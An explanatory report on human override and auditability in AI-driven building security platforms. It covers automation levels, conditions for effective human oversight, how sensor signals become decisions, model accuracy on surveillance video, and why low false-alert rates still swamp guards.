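# Human override and auditability in AI-driven integrated security systems

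## The parts of an integrated security system, and what override and audit mean

An integrated security platform is software that receives events from a building's cameras, door controllers and building controls, and can send commands back to them. The equipment maker Motorola Solutions sells one. Segil, a vice president there, defines the product in *How AI Can Transform Integrated Security* as a centralised platform that combines access control, video cameras, video analytics and intruder detection. Offices, hospitals, universities and apartment blocks use such platforms. Older systems mostly kept records for people to consult. Newer ones use AI to interpret events, and some will lock a door or dismiss an alert before anyone has looked at it. Override means that a person can stop or reverse what the software has done, and auditability means that someone can work out afterwards why the software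 did it.

### Three systems and the platform above them

Cameras supply pictures, which analytics software processes to detect events such as a person in a closed area or a vehicle stopped where it should not be. The system can send a camera only a few commands, such as to record or, on some models, to turn or zoom.

The access control system's readers, controllers and locks control who may open which door and when. A reader accepts a card, a PIN or a signal from a phone, the controller checks it against stored permissions, and the lock releases or stays shut. A sensor on the door detects whether it is open, so the system can generate the door-ajar and forced-open alerts that Brivo, a cloud-based vendor, advertises. Brivo's customers can use a phone to unlock a door, disable a pass or change a door's schedule.

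The building automation system runs ventilation, lighting, lifts and similar equipment. Spaces4Learning's *Building Security Systems* (2021) describes occupancy sensors that switch on the lights in offices and conference rooms and adjust the airflow. In a fire, the same system signals the ventilation to stop delivering fresh air.

The platform sits above all three and translates between them. Siemens sells one called Desigo CC. Its 2022 brochure, *Desigo CC for Security*, lists the shared communication protocols that make this possible, including BACnet and Modbus for building equipment and ONVIF for many cameras. Much installed equipment predates this kind of integration. *Hardware is the Foundation of our Future* (2026), from ASIS International, the professional body for security managers, notes that the traditional chains (camera to recorder to archive, door panel to controller to database)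 were designed for recording and retrieval, not automated response.

### What linking adds

When someone forces a door at night, an access control system on its own registers only that the door opened without a valid badge. Motorola Solutions' *Propped or Forced Door* (2023), a sales brief for hospitals, describes how a linked system responds. The system alerts staff on their own devices, brings up the relevant cameras on screen, and tracks the intruder through the building by appearance while locating the nearest guards. Those guards set off with an image and a location, and the platform logs the incident.

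Other products extend the chain to building systems such as lighting and ventilation. The Security Industry Association's *2026 Security Megatrends* (2025), a trade body's annual forecast, describes campuses where a threat triggers automated alerts and a lockdown, and where the lighting picks out people who should not be there. A platform configured that way could lock the corridor beyond the forced door and turn on its lights. Ventilation plays a smaller part. Honeywell's *A close watch over people and protected areas* describes camera motion detection that starts lights or air handling when people enter an area, so the fans may start for an intruder as well as for staff.

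Linking cameras, doors and sensors gives the platform better evidence. A door sensor alert could mean a burglar, a gust of wind, a faulty contact or an employee leaving, and camera footage often shows which. Steve Van Till, Brivo's founder, claims in Buildings' *AI Under Watch* that algorithms perform much better on combined camera, door and sensor data than on camera images alone. This is plausible, but he sells such a product and offers no figures.

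Linking also lets the platform respond to an event in one system with a command in another, so a mistake in one system can affect others. For example, a mistaken forced-door event that would only send a guard to check the door in an unlinked building may lock a corridor that people are using in a linked one.

### Four degrees of automation

How much this matters depends on what the software may do without a person. The table follows the forced door through four degrees.

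| Degree | What the platform does | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Stores the door event and the footage | Finds the event later by searching |
| Alerts | Sends the guard a message with live video | Judges the event and chooses a response |
| Recommends | Also proposes locking the corridor | Approves, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Acts | Locks the corridor | Stops or reverses the command, given time and a means |

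Vendors sell all four in 2026. Recording is universal. Commercial Observer's *Security Company Brivo's Eeva Aims to Enhance Property Safeguards* (2026) describes a video agent, introduced in March, that monitors video from ordinary cameras for events the customer has specified and alerts managers by text or email. *Johnson Controls Raises the Bar for Smart Building Security*, a promotional piece in HVACR Global, describes Johnson Controls software that recommends a response by opening an incident record with the steps already filled in.

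Vendors make their largest claims about products that act. *ISC West 2026 in Las Vegas* (Jones, 2026), a trade show preview on Motorola Solutions' own blog, describes a product named Operator that carries out pre-written response plans by itself once it has confirmed an incident in a shop. In a university, when no plan covers an incident, the same product only recommends a procedure. In its press release for the show, Motorola Solutions (2026) calls the general direction "autonomous, orchestrated response". Because the degree of automation varies by action, whether a platform "is autonomous" is too coarse a question for a buyer to ask.

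Clearing an alert is an act in the sense used here, because it decides that no guard will look at the alert. It is easy to overlook because no lock moves. The vendor Ambient.ai claims, in *Ambient.ai Expands Ambient Access Intelligence with New Agentic Capabilities* (2026), that its software compares every door alert with video and clears more than 95% of them without human intervention.

Automatic action also predates AI. Siemens' 2022 brochure describes doors that open automatically for evacuation once a fire alarm is confirmed, a function that fire codes govern separately. AI changes the trigger, which used to be a fixed rule and may now be a statistical judgement about what a camera image shows.

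These claims deserve some skepticism. Geoff Kohl, who edited the Security Industry Association's forecast, conceded in SecurityInfoWatch's *SIA’s 2026 Security Megatrends Push Strategic Change* that vendors may be overmarketing many current AI products. He still described the industry as leaning towards giving AI more "authority of action, within reason". SecurityInfoWatch's *How AI Is Rewriting the Economics of Physical Security* (2026) reports that separate AI agents also increasingly operate security platforms through the platforms' programming interfaces.

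### Override, override point and audit trail

An override is a human action that stops, reverses or replaces a command from the platform. For example, Siemens says operators can override the system to lock or unlock doors in areas such as data centres. Brivo's *If It's Worth Protecting* advertises a single voice command that locks every door in a building. A manager's use of that command is an override only if it countermands one the platform has already given.

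An override point is a designated place, device or step at which a named person can override the system. Examples are a release button on the guard's console, a key switch beside the door, and an approval step that holds a lockdown until a supervisor confirms it. "Designated" and "named" matter because a control that nobody has been assigned to use, or that staff cannot find at night, gives no assurance. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to assign oversight in general explicitly to people and train them for it.

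SecurityInfoWatch's *AI and Machine Learning in Security* distinguishes a human "in the loop", who takes part in every decision, from a human "on the loop", who supervises automation that acts independently. A platform that recommends actions has a human in the loop, while a platform that acts on its own has a human on the loop only if someone is actually watching and can intervene. Automatic clearing of alerts meets that test only if someone later checks a sample of the cleared alerts.

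An audit trail is the set of stored records from which someone can later reconstruct what the system did, on what inputs and on whose authority. Footage of the forced door is not enough, because it shows the intruder but not which rule or score led the platform to lock the corridor, or whether a guard approved the command. The trail should also include people's reasons. The template that Gaube and colleagues offer for documenting oversight includes the rationale for each decision, for accountability and audit.

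Vendors use "audit trail" more loosely. In *Ambient.ai Introduces New Agentic Physical Security Capabilities for Monitoring and Investigations* (2026), the "full audit trail" applies to the links investigators use to share case files. It helps show who received the evidence, but not why the software flagged one event rather than another.

Override and audit work at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or corrects a single output, from two slower kinds. Systemic oversight looks for patterns and leads to retraining or redesign, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In a building, the guard who unlocks the corridor is exercising real-time oversight. Systemic oversight happens when a security manager notices that one door produces most of the month's mistaken lockdowns, which is possible only if the platform kept adequate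 records of each lockdown and override.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A release button on the console does not guarantee that anyone will use it well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

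Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The guard has it if pressing the release button opens the corridor door. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to work, such as a malfunctioning stop button. A pseudo-option in a building could be harder to notice. For example, the guard might unlock the door, and the platform might lock it again two seconds later because it still classifies the threat as active.

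Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to make the decision, including which action would help. The knowledge need not be perfect. The guard needs to see the video from the forced door and know that the platform has locked the corridor and whether people are inside it. A red banner reading "high threat" provides none of this information.

Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Fatigue and boredom both remove it, so they count oversight as ineffective if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. In building security, the obvious example is a lone guard at four in the morning, nine hours into a shift of harmless door alerts.

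The last condition, fitting intentions, requires that the person wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests. People rarely fail to meet it out of malice, and incentives are probably the more common cause. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand. For example, a guard who must fill out forms for twenty minutes after unlocking a corridor has a reason to leave it locked.

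According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If the guard could not see the video, or the button did not work, then on this account the guard was not responsible for the outcome, even if the employer's job description says otherwise. Gaube and colleagues describe this situation as an illusion of control, in which people are held responsible without having the means to prevent harm.

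The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and no experiment established them. Sterz and colleagues say that other definitions are possible and that effectiveness comes in degrees. Two later papers use the list. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use it to think about screens for people who check AI output, and Gaube and colleagues build their conditions for successful intervention on it. The psychologist Markus Langer is an author of all three papers, so the later two corroborate the list less than independent work would. It is still a good practical checklist, because each condition points to something a building owner can inspect.

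### Errors, and a building to count them in

A false alert is an alert for a harmless event. Buildings gives the example of software that mistakes a car's brake lights for fire. A missed event is a real event for which the platform raised no alert, or cleared the alert it had raised. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. It doesn't count missed events, so a platform that raised one correct alert in a year and missed fifty break-ins would have a precision of 100%.

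Later calculations use a hypothetical office building with 2,000 staff, 200 controlled doors, 300 cameras and 20,000 badge events a day, an average of ten per employee and 100 per door. The cameras produce 7,200 hours of video every day, and watching all of it one feed at a time would take 900 people working eight-hour shifts. No office will employ that many guards, so what the guards look at depends almost entirely on which alerts they receive.

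Suppose a platform scores 20,000 badge events in one day, three of which are uses of a stolen card. It raises 40 alerts, two of which concern the stolen card. It has therefore missed one event and raised 38 false alerts, and its precision is 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. Yet it wrongly flagged only 38 of the 19,997 harmless events, or 0.19%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the software misjudges fewer than one harmless event in 500, even though 19 out of 20 alerts that reach the guard at the console are false.

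Ambient.ai's 95% is yet another quantity, the share of alerts that the software removes from the guard's queue. It does not measure how many of those alerts were real. If the example building produced 200 door alerts in a day, clearing 95% would leave the guard with ten. Whether that helps the guard or creates a risk depends on whether any of the other 190, which no guard has seen, were real.

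## How the platform turns sensor signals into a decision

At 7 p.m. the sensor on the loading-bay door of the example office building detects that the door has been open for 90 seconds. Three minutes earlier, an employee who usually leaves by 5:30 used a badge there, and the camera above the door shows a figure partly hidden by a large object. Each of these signals means little on its own. The platform goes through six steps to decide whether to ignore them, message the guard or lock the corridor beyond the door, and it loses some information at each step.

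### From the door sensor to the lock

The table follows the event through the chain, with illustrative scores.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | The door's position, a card, light reaching the camera | "Open 90 seconds", a card number with a time, a video stream | Who is holding the door, whether the card's owner is carrying it, anything outside the frame |
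| Detection | The video stream | Labels such as "person, 0.71" and "large object, 0.55" | Every detail that no label covers |
| Matching | The door event, the badge event and the labels | One incident containing all three | Related events outside the time window or at an unlinked door |
| Risk score | The incident and statistics from past data | One number, here 0.75 | Which signals produced the number, and how reliable each was |
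| Choice of response | The number and a set of thresholds | "Lock the inner corridor" | Whether the score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it |
| Command | The chosen response | An instruction to the door controller | The reason for the instruction |

Detection discards the most data, partly because software removes frames from the video before a model processes it. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) tested small vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They took one frame every two seconds from videos shorter than a minute, and 32 frames from anything longer. For a ten-minute video, that is about one frame every 19 seconds, long enough for someone to walk through a door between frames. They acknowledge that this kind of sampling can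 miss brief events, and they also left out the sound.

Commercial products follow a similar sequence. *How Agentic AI Security Solves the Scale Problem in Physical Security* (Ashok, 2026) describes how Ambient.ai's software breaks video into objects, people and movements, and stores tags for each with a place and time. Another layer then assesses the activity in context, such as whether the person is in a restricted zone. The tags let an investigator search hundreds of cameras by typing a description. Details without tags remain in the footage, but later steps that work only from tags can't use them.

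To match a door event to camera footage, the platform needs a common clock and a map of which camera covers which door. If the door controller's clock runs four minutes behind the camera's, the platform may attach footage of an empty loading bay to the door event, and the later steps could not detect the mistake.

Someone at the vendor or in the building has to choose the thresholds, even when every earlier step is learned. Researchers often report how well a model ranks abnormal clips above normal ones, but Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* that a good ranking does not determine the score at which an operator should raise an alert. In the example, assume that the platform messages the guard at a score of 0.3 and locks the corridor at 0.7.

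The door controller then receives only an instruction to lock, so nobody can recover the earlier steps unless the platform stores them.

### Fixed rules

The oldest way to combine events is to write rules that specify which combinations matter. *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection* (Mavroeidis, Vishi and Jøsang, 2018) applies this approach at the University of Oslo's informatics department. The system checks records from card readers, office keypads and wireless network access points against its rules. One rule raises an alert when someone opens an office but has no record of entering the building. Another detects people who entered and never left. The rules also sort incidents by threat level. Three wrong keypad codes in a row count as red, while two wrong codes followed quickly by the right one count as green.

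One of the ten test scenarios shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. An employee, V, enters the building at 22:41 beside a colleague, K, who scans his card for both of them. V climbs to the ninth floor, opens the office of a third employee, P, with P's passcode, and takes a flash drive. K meanwhile goes into his office and then leaves, so V has to use his own card to get out.

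Three alerts result. P's office opened although P had not entered the building, V's device joined the network although V had not entered, and V left although V had not entered. The last two both occurred because V came in on K's card. An honest employee who walked in behind a colleague would set off the same two alerts, so a guard who sees three alerts does not have three independent reasons for suspicion.

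All eleven student analysts who worked on the scenarios identified the culprits, which is good evidence that linked records help people reconstruct an incident. It provides little evidence about how well the rules would generate alerts, because Mavroeidis and colleagues did not measure how many alerts the rules would raise in an ordinary week. In the scenario they describe in full, the analysts also knew from the start that someone had broken into the office.

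Anyone can read a rule and see why it fired, but a rule covers only the situations its author thought of. A rule such as "alert if the loading-bay door stays open for more than 60 seconds after 6 p.m." would fire at every late delivery until somebody wrote an exception.

### Learned scores, and three signals with one cause

A learned score replaces the yes-or-no rule with weights estimated from past data, often by comparison with a behaviour baseline. Products may use complicated models, but a simple version shows how weak signals combine. For each signal, it divides how often the signal occurs on evenings with a break-in by how often it occurs on harmless evenings, then multiplies these ratios together. The figures here are hypothetical.

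| Signal at the loading bay | Share of break-in evenings | Share of harmless evenings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door held open | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Badge used at an unusual hour | 45% | 3% | 15 |
| Camera model reports a possible intruder | 50% | 5% | 10 |

Suppose that a break-in happens on one evening in 1,000, so the odds before any signal arrives are 1 to 999. The door signal alone raises the probability of a break-in to about 2%. The badge alone raises it to 1.5%, and the camera alone to 1%. No sensible threshold would react to any of these. With all three, the calculation is:

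(1 ÷ 999) × 20 × 15 × 10 ≈ 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. This is the 0.75 in the earlier table, and it is enough to lock the corridor.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent of one another, both on harmless evenings and on break-in evenings. A late delivery violates that condition because it can cause all three signals. An employee stays late to receive it, which explains the badge signal, and props the door open for the courier. The box then hides the courier from the camera. Suppose one harmless evening in 100 brings such a delivery, and that it always produces all three signals.

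Over 100,000 evenings there would be 100 break-ins. If 60%, 45% and 50% of them produce the respective signals independently, 13 or 14 produce all three. About 1,000 deliveries also produce all three. When all three signals occur, the chance of a break-in is therefore about 1.3%, but the platform's score is 75%. The score is too high because the formula treats three signals from one delivery as separate pieces of evidence. Even if every break-in produced all three signals, deliveries that did so would still outnumber break-ins ten to one.

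Linking systems therefore helps a great deal when the second signal has a different cause from the first, but hardly at all when both come from the same event. A designer can reduce this problem by scoring combinations of signals instead of single ones, but a building rarely has enough break-ins to learn from. It is easier to give the platform the record that separates the two explanations, in this case the delivery bookings.

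Borodin and colleagues note that many systems combining pictures, motion and sound give each source an equal or fixed weight, which can work badly when the useful evidence shifts from one source to another. With fixed weights, a camera model that can barely make out the figure at the loading bay would still contribute its full factor of ten. Ashok's account of Ambient.ai's product gives no weights or formula, so a buyer would have to ask how the product treats blurred images and signals that share a cause.

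### Models that describe the scene, and agents that choose a response

A vision-language model can work from a written description instead of a table of ratios. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested a two-model version of this approach. The first model writes a short description of the video. The second, which works only with text, scores how strongly that description implies each label on a list, such as "fighting" or "normal". The system then picks the label with the highest score. An operator can look for a new kind of event by adding a label, without retraining either model.

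The drawback is that the second model never processes the video, so its result can depend on a single verb in the description. "A man holds a door and carries a box" will probably be classified as harmless, while "a man forces a door and carries an object" may be classified as burglary. The result also depends on the list of labels, since the model can only give a delivery a label that is on the list.

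In an AI agent, the model also chooses which records to look up and which command to send. This is the design's main appeal. An agent with access to the delivery bookings could find the common cause that the multiplied score missed, without anyone writing a rule about deliveries.

There is little direct evidence that agents beat rules, and what exists comes from computer security. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared fixed rules with a language-model agent that decided which network alerts to escalate. The rules caught 75% of the real threats and the agent caught all of them, and neither escalated a harmless alert. But the test contained only six synthetic alerts, so 75% must mean three threats out of four, and the agent caught just one more threat than the rules did.

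Some designs divide the work among several agents, such as one each for cameras, doors and badges. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), also about computer security, cites studies in which such agents conform to earlier answers, and in which an early error spreads through their shared record. Suppose the camera agent writes "intruder with a tool" about the courier. If the door and badge agents read that line before they assess their own data, their agreement adds little evidence, and one mistake again looks like three findings, this time with a fluent explanation.

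### What vendors say their products do unaided

Vendors in 2025 and 2026 describe products that carry out most of this chain without a person. In ASIS International's *Human and Tech Collaboration*, Jordan Hill, co-founder of the vendor HiveWatch, writes that AI systems now make first-pass decisions by themselves and manage "the 90 percent of scenarios that follow established patterns". For a forced door, he says, such a platform examines the video, other sensors, known patterns, the place and the time, then either handles the event itself or passes it to a person with the context attached.

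Hill also claims that "in some instances" security teams cut the time to resolve alerts by more than 90%. He names no customer and gives no data or method, and "in some instances" could mean only two sites. Even if the figure is right, it is a poor measure of security, because software that closed every alert after one second would achieve the same reduction and miss every break-in. The figure is informative only alongside a count of the real events that the software closed.

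Ashok claims that Ambient.ai's product detects over 150 kinds of threat, including loitering, fights and drawn weapons, and that teams using it resolve more than 80% of alerts in under a minute. Customers can configure a weapon alert to trigger a lockdown without human verification. This is an option more than a recommendation, since the same article says that weapon detection typically needs such verification before critical action.

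Ashok also writes that the vast majority of alerts for forced or held doors come from legitimate activity. If that is true, Ambient.ai's 95% clearance rate is very weak evidence of accuracy. If 99 of every 100 door alerts are harmless, software that cleared 95 of the 100 at random would clear about 94 correctly.

Other vendors emphasise action outside the building. In *Transforming physical security with Agentic AI*, Steve Lindsey, technology chief of LiveView Technologies, describes agents that use loudspeakers and spotlights to drive people away and, if someone stays, collect and label the video evidence. He writes that humans "will always govern" such systems but offers no test results.

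A search of research preprints found no independent test of the HiveWatch, Ambient.ai or LiveView products, though one may exist elsewhere. Academic researchers have instead tested general-purpose models and small open models on surveillance clips. These results do not transfer directly to commercial products, which may use models trained for the task, but they give some idea of how hard the detection step is.

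### How accurate the models are on surveillance video

In *Thinking with Cameras*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the computer-vision company SenseTime, report the test closest to the case of the unclear image at the loading bay. They used 1,000 security camera clips, 100 in each of ten categories of event, so random guessing would score 10%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named the right category for 59.3% of the clips and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna for 57.6%. When the models received only the central ninth of the picture, which can leave part of the event out of view, their scores fell by about 15 percentage points, to 45.0% and 42.4%.

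Training on similar footage helps. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model partly on 13,133 clips from the same collection, and it reached 75.6% on the full picture. It still sometimes described running as walking and overlooked falls.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model tends to miss events or raise false alerts. Yao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an older and cheaper model, clips of one to three seconds and asked whether anything abnormal was happening. When asked a plain question about one-second clips from one collection, the model raised no false alerts but flagged only 1.85% of the abnormal clips. It did best with three-second clips and a prompt that listed the kinds of event to look for, finding 53% of the abnormal clips, and 81% of its alerts were right. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) reports the same tendency in other models, which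 chose "Normal Video" when uncertain.

In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite problem. They tested 13 models on 740 videos, 481 of which led up to an accident. A model had to warn after the danger became visible and at least one second before the harm. Models that did better on the dangerous videos also tended to warn more often on the harmless ones (correlation 0.64). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a first warning that was both well timed and about the right danger in only 20.0% of the dangerous videos.

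The setting made a large difference. On home-monitoring and fixed-camera clips, Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning correctly in 56.2% of the dangerous videos and gave at least one warning in 22.7% of the harmless ones. It gave a warning in 81.9% of harmless dashcam videos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger in a home looks unusual, while ordinary traffic looks much like traffic just before a crash. An office corridor at night is probably closer to the home, while a busy loading bay, with its vehicles and heavy boxes, may be closer to the road. At the 22.7% rate, the guard would get about 45 false alerts from 200 harmless clips a day.

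These results conflict less than they seem to. Yao and colleagues asked a model one question about each short clip. Zhao and colleagues asked a model to check for danger every 0.3 seconds, and counted a harmless video as a false alert if the model gave even one warning. The wording of the question and how often it is repeated can therefore push a model towards missed events or false alerts, so a buyer can't tell which error to expect just from knowing which model a product uses.

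Borodin and colleagues found that one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, classified about 90% of clips correctly with a basic instruction but 61% when the instruction included worked examples. Extra training removed much of this sensitivity to wording and raised a model with only two billion parameters to 91% accuracy. That model found 86% of the incidents, and 98% of its alerts were correct.

The model's 98% precision would fall sharply in a real building, where incidents are much rarer than in the test set. Nearly half of the test clips showed incidents, and the published figures imply that the model wrongly flagged just under 2% of the normal clips. If a building produced 10,000 clips, ten of which showed real incidents, the guard would receive about 200 false alerts and eight or nine real ones, a precision of about 4%.

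Privacy measures can increase false alerts. Benschop and colleagues tested four small open models on clips that showed either a fight or normal activity. The models classified 82% to 86% of the clips correctly, with false-alert rates between 8.5% and 24.5%. Blurring people's faces raised the false-alert rate for all four models, by between 2 and 10.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that such models show promise for simple tasks but are not yet reliable enough for complex autonomous surveillance.

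None of these tests included the strongest models on sale by October 2026, which may well do better. The tests also cover only part of the chain. *VESSI* (2026) similarly notes that an earlier comparison of nine video-language models provides a benchmark but does not define a working surveillance system. A building owner needs to know how often the platform locks the wrong corridor, which also depends on the matching, the weights and the thresholds.

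Speed and cost limit how a platform can use these models. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured a typical delay of 3.5 seconds for each three-second window of video with the fastest model, GPT-5.4 mini. They estimated that Claude Opus 4.7 would cost up to $12,000 a day to watch one camera continuously, or $3.6 million a day for the 300 cameras in the example building. The cheapest open models would cost about $49 a day per camera, or $14,700 for the building, but they needed more than 100 seconds per window on the researchers' hardware. Prices will fall, but while they remain near these levels, an owner would run a cheap detector on every camera and send only selected clips to a large model. The large model can then correct the detector's false alerts, but it can't catch events the detector missed because it never receives them.

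## How learned behaviour baselines produce false alerts

In the loading-bay example, the late badge event raised the platform's score because the employee usually leaves by 5:30 p.m. The platform takes that "usually" from a behaviour baseline, a statistical description of normal activity learned from past data. A score against a baseline measures how unusual an event is, not how dangerous it is. Most unusual events in an office are harmless. People work late, swap shifts, or take another staircase because painters have closed the usual one. Break-ins are so rare by comparison that even a very accurate baseline produces far more false alerts than real ones. (Not every false alert involves a baseline. A camera model that mistakes an umbrella for a gun has made an error of object recognition.)

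### From a door log to an anomaly score

*Security Log Analysis with Explainable Machine Learning* (Aronsson and Bengtsson, 2021), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, goes through the whole process on a real door log. The log covers 924 days at a company building with 14 doors and 671 cardholders. Only 28% of its 1.07 million entries identify a person. Most of the others record only that a door opened or closed, or that someone pressed an exit button, which people use instead of a card to leave through most doors.

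The model received five facts, or features, about each badge event: the door, the hour, the weekday, whether the system accepted or refused the card, and the time since that person's previous badge event. The choice of features limits what the model can treat as normal. For example, none of the five marks public holidays, so the model cannot distinguish a holiday that falls on a Monday from any other Monday.

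The next choice was whose past behaviour to compare each event with. One model for the whole building would learn mainly the most common route, from the staff entrance to the production door, and might treat it as normal for everyone. A separate model for each person would have too little data for some people and none for new staff. It would also treat anything a person did regularly, including misuse, as normal.

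Aronsson and Bengtsson compromised by grouping people with similar habits, a technique called clustering. They described each person with 45 numbers, which give the share of that person's badge events at each of the 14 doors, on each day of the week and in each hour of the day. The algorithm starts with every person in a group of one, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds the least variation. After dividing the data by access permissions, they ended up with four groups of 311, 119, 215 and 52 people. Two groups worked mostly weekday shifts, and the other two worked more nights and weekends.

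Autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it, learned each group's normal behaviour. The compressed version has too little room for every detail, so training favours the most common patterns. For a group that works weekday mornings, such a network would reproduce "staff entrance, Tuesday, 7 a.m." almost perfectly but "payroll archive, Sunday, 3 a.m." badly, because the training data contained few or no events like the latter. The size of the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. Each group had one network trained on single badge events, which can catch an odd hour, and another trained on pairs of consecutive events, which can catch an odd route. The training data covered almost two years, up to January 2020.

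Finally, they needed a threshold above which an event counts as an anomaly. Nobody had marked which past events were harmful, so they set the threshold from the scores alone, at three standard deviations above the average training score for single events and four for pairs. A rule like this flags the most unusual events in a building even if nothing harmful has ever happened there.

The model flagged an entry through the office door at 10:48 on a Thursday morning. The door and the hour were ordinary for that group, but the person's previous badge event was about 558 days earlier. An employee returning from long leave would have produced the same record as a thief using a forgotten card.

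### What tests on real logs have measured

Aronsson and Bengtsson report that their method reduced the number of log events needing manual inspection by 95.6%. Like the clearance rates that vendors advertise, this figure measures how much the software filtered out and is weak evidence of accuracy. The log contained no known attacks and the researchers simulated none, so they could not calculate how many attacks the model would catch. They acknowledge that the data may contain only normal behaviour, in which case every alert was false.

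If the 95.6% applies to the test period, from January to August 2020, the model left about 2,660 of 60,430 events for a person to check, or 12 a day. At the same rate, the example office building, with 20,000 badge events a day, would have 880 to check daily. The test period also included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many workplaces changed their routines, so the model may have flagged more events than in an ordinary year.

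The thesis also explains alerts with a method called SHAP, which divides the anomaly score among the features. A guard could see, for instance, that the hour contributed more than the door. Aronsson and Bengtsson conclude that these explanations helped in understanding what caused an anomaly, but the evidence is thin because only one security expert from industry reviewed them. Even a good explanation shows only why the event was unusual. For the person who returned after 558 days, it would presumably point to the long gap, and the guard would still have to find out who was holding the card.

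To estimate what share of attacks a system catches, researchers need known attacks, which they usually have to invent. *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Cyber, Physical, and Socio-Technical Models* (Cheh, 2019) added simulated intrusions to 14 months of real card taps from a railway station, 141,357 taps by 590 people. The baseline was a Markov model, essentially a table of how often each person goes from one room to each of the others. If someone nearly always goes from the pump room to the staff room, a tap at the server room right after the pump room gets a low probability and so counts as suspicious.

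People's movements in the real data were regular enough that such a model could be expected to work. In 97% of the combinations of person, starting room and destination, the person used at most five different routes during the 14 months. For each simulated intrusion, Cheh picked a point in someone's movements, chose a target room at random and added the taps along the shortest route there. The insertion rate was 5%.

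The peer-reviewed journal paper *Data-driven Model-based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs* (Cheh, Thakore and colleagues, 2019) reports scores of 0.80 and 0.85 for two versions of its model. The score, a standard measure of ranking called the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious tap looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.85, the ordinary tap would look more suspicious in about 15 of every 100 pairs. This is useful for deciding which records to read first, but far too weak for deciding when to lock doors. The simulation may also overstate the model's accuracy, because a random target room is often one that the cardholder seldom visits, whereas an employee who steals from a room he enters every day leaves no unusual taps.

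The data closest to the example building come from *Physical Access Log Analysis*, by Poh, Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Certis in Singapore. The study used real logs from two office buildings with more than 300 doors. The company occupying them had over 5,000 employees, who produced about 27,000 badge events on a normal weekday. The software grouped people by job, department and badge habits, then gave each person a daily risk score based on how far they were from the centre of their group.

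The paper describes three cases that the software flagged on 3 July 2018. In the first, several visitors had shared a temporary pass that opened a highly restricted area. The second involved someone who came in only at certain hours, possibly because they worked mostly elsewhere. The third involved an employee who entered on days with no assigned duties. The shared pass was a real weakness, and the company tightened its rules for temporary passes. But the paper does not report that any of the three cases was an attack, and it gives no error rates. It estimates that the method cuts the work of finding suspicious access by 30% to 50%, but shows no calculation.

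Poh and colleagues also let the security manager set how many people the software flags each day. This keeps the workload predictable, but the software flags the same number even on days when nobody has done anything wrong. If it flags ten people a day and one real incident occurs every ten days, at most one alert in 100 can be real, however good the model is.

*Behavior-Based Anomaly Detection in Log Data of Physical Access Control Systems* (2022) describes a proof of concept in which software called AECID learns normal sequences and correlations from a building's access log, then detects stolen and cloned cards. The abstract describes the detection as effective but gives no rates, and it doesn't specify whether the card misuse was real or staged. A proof of concept can show that such misuse is detectable, but a building owner also needs to know how many innocent cardholders the software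 would flag.

Hasel Mehri, Wester and colleagues (2023) built profiles of hospital staff from computer logs of who had opened which patient files. Their paper, *Mitigating Privilege Misuse in Access Control through Anomaly Detection*, reports a false-positive rate (the share of harmless events wrongly flagged) below 0.001, or 0.1%, the lowest published error rate among these studies. It also states that the system can detect several attack scenarios.

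This result does not transfer directly to doors. The hospital log records each request to open patient data, including the time and the computer's wall socket. A door log misses people who press an exit button to leave or walk in behind a colleague. The hospital profiles, in their basic form, were also tolerant. The software sorted all past requests into patterns and treated a pattern as normal for an employee if even one of that employee's requests had matched it. This tolerance reduces false alerts but makes misuse harder to detect.

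### Why a 0.1% error rate is not low enough

Suppose, generously, that a door baseline in the example building matched the hospital figure and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless events. Suppose also that the building has one real incident every ten days, that each incident is a single badge event, and that the platform catches 90% of them. The daily figures are then:

False alerts: 20,000 × 0.001 = 20

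Real alerts: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Precision: 0.09 ÷ 20.09 ≈ 0.45%, or about one alert in 223

The guard would have to work through about 11 days of alerts for each real one, because the base rate of real incidents is so low. Ten days include roughly 200,000 harmless events and one incident, so an error rate of about 0.1% on the harmless events still produces 200 false alerts.

| Share of harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Real alerts |
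|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 20 | about 1 in 223 |
| 0.01% | 2 | about 1 in 23 |
| 0.001% | 0.2 | about 1 in 3 |

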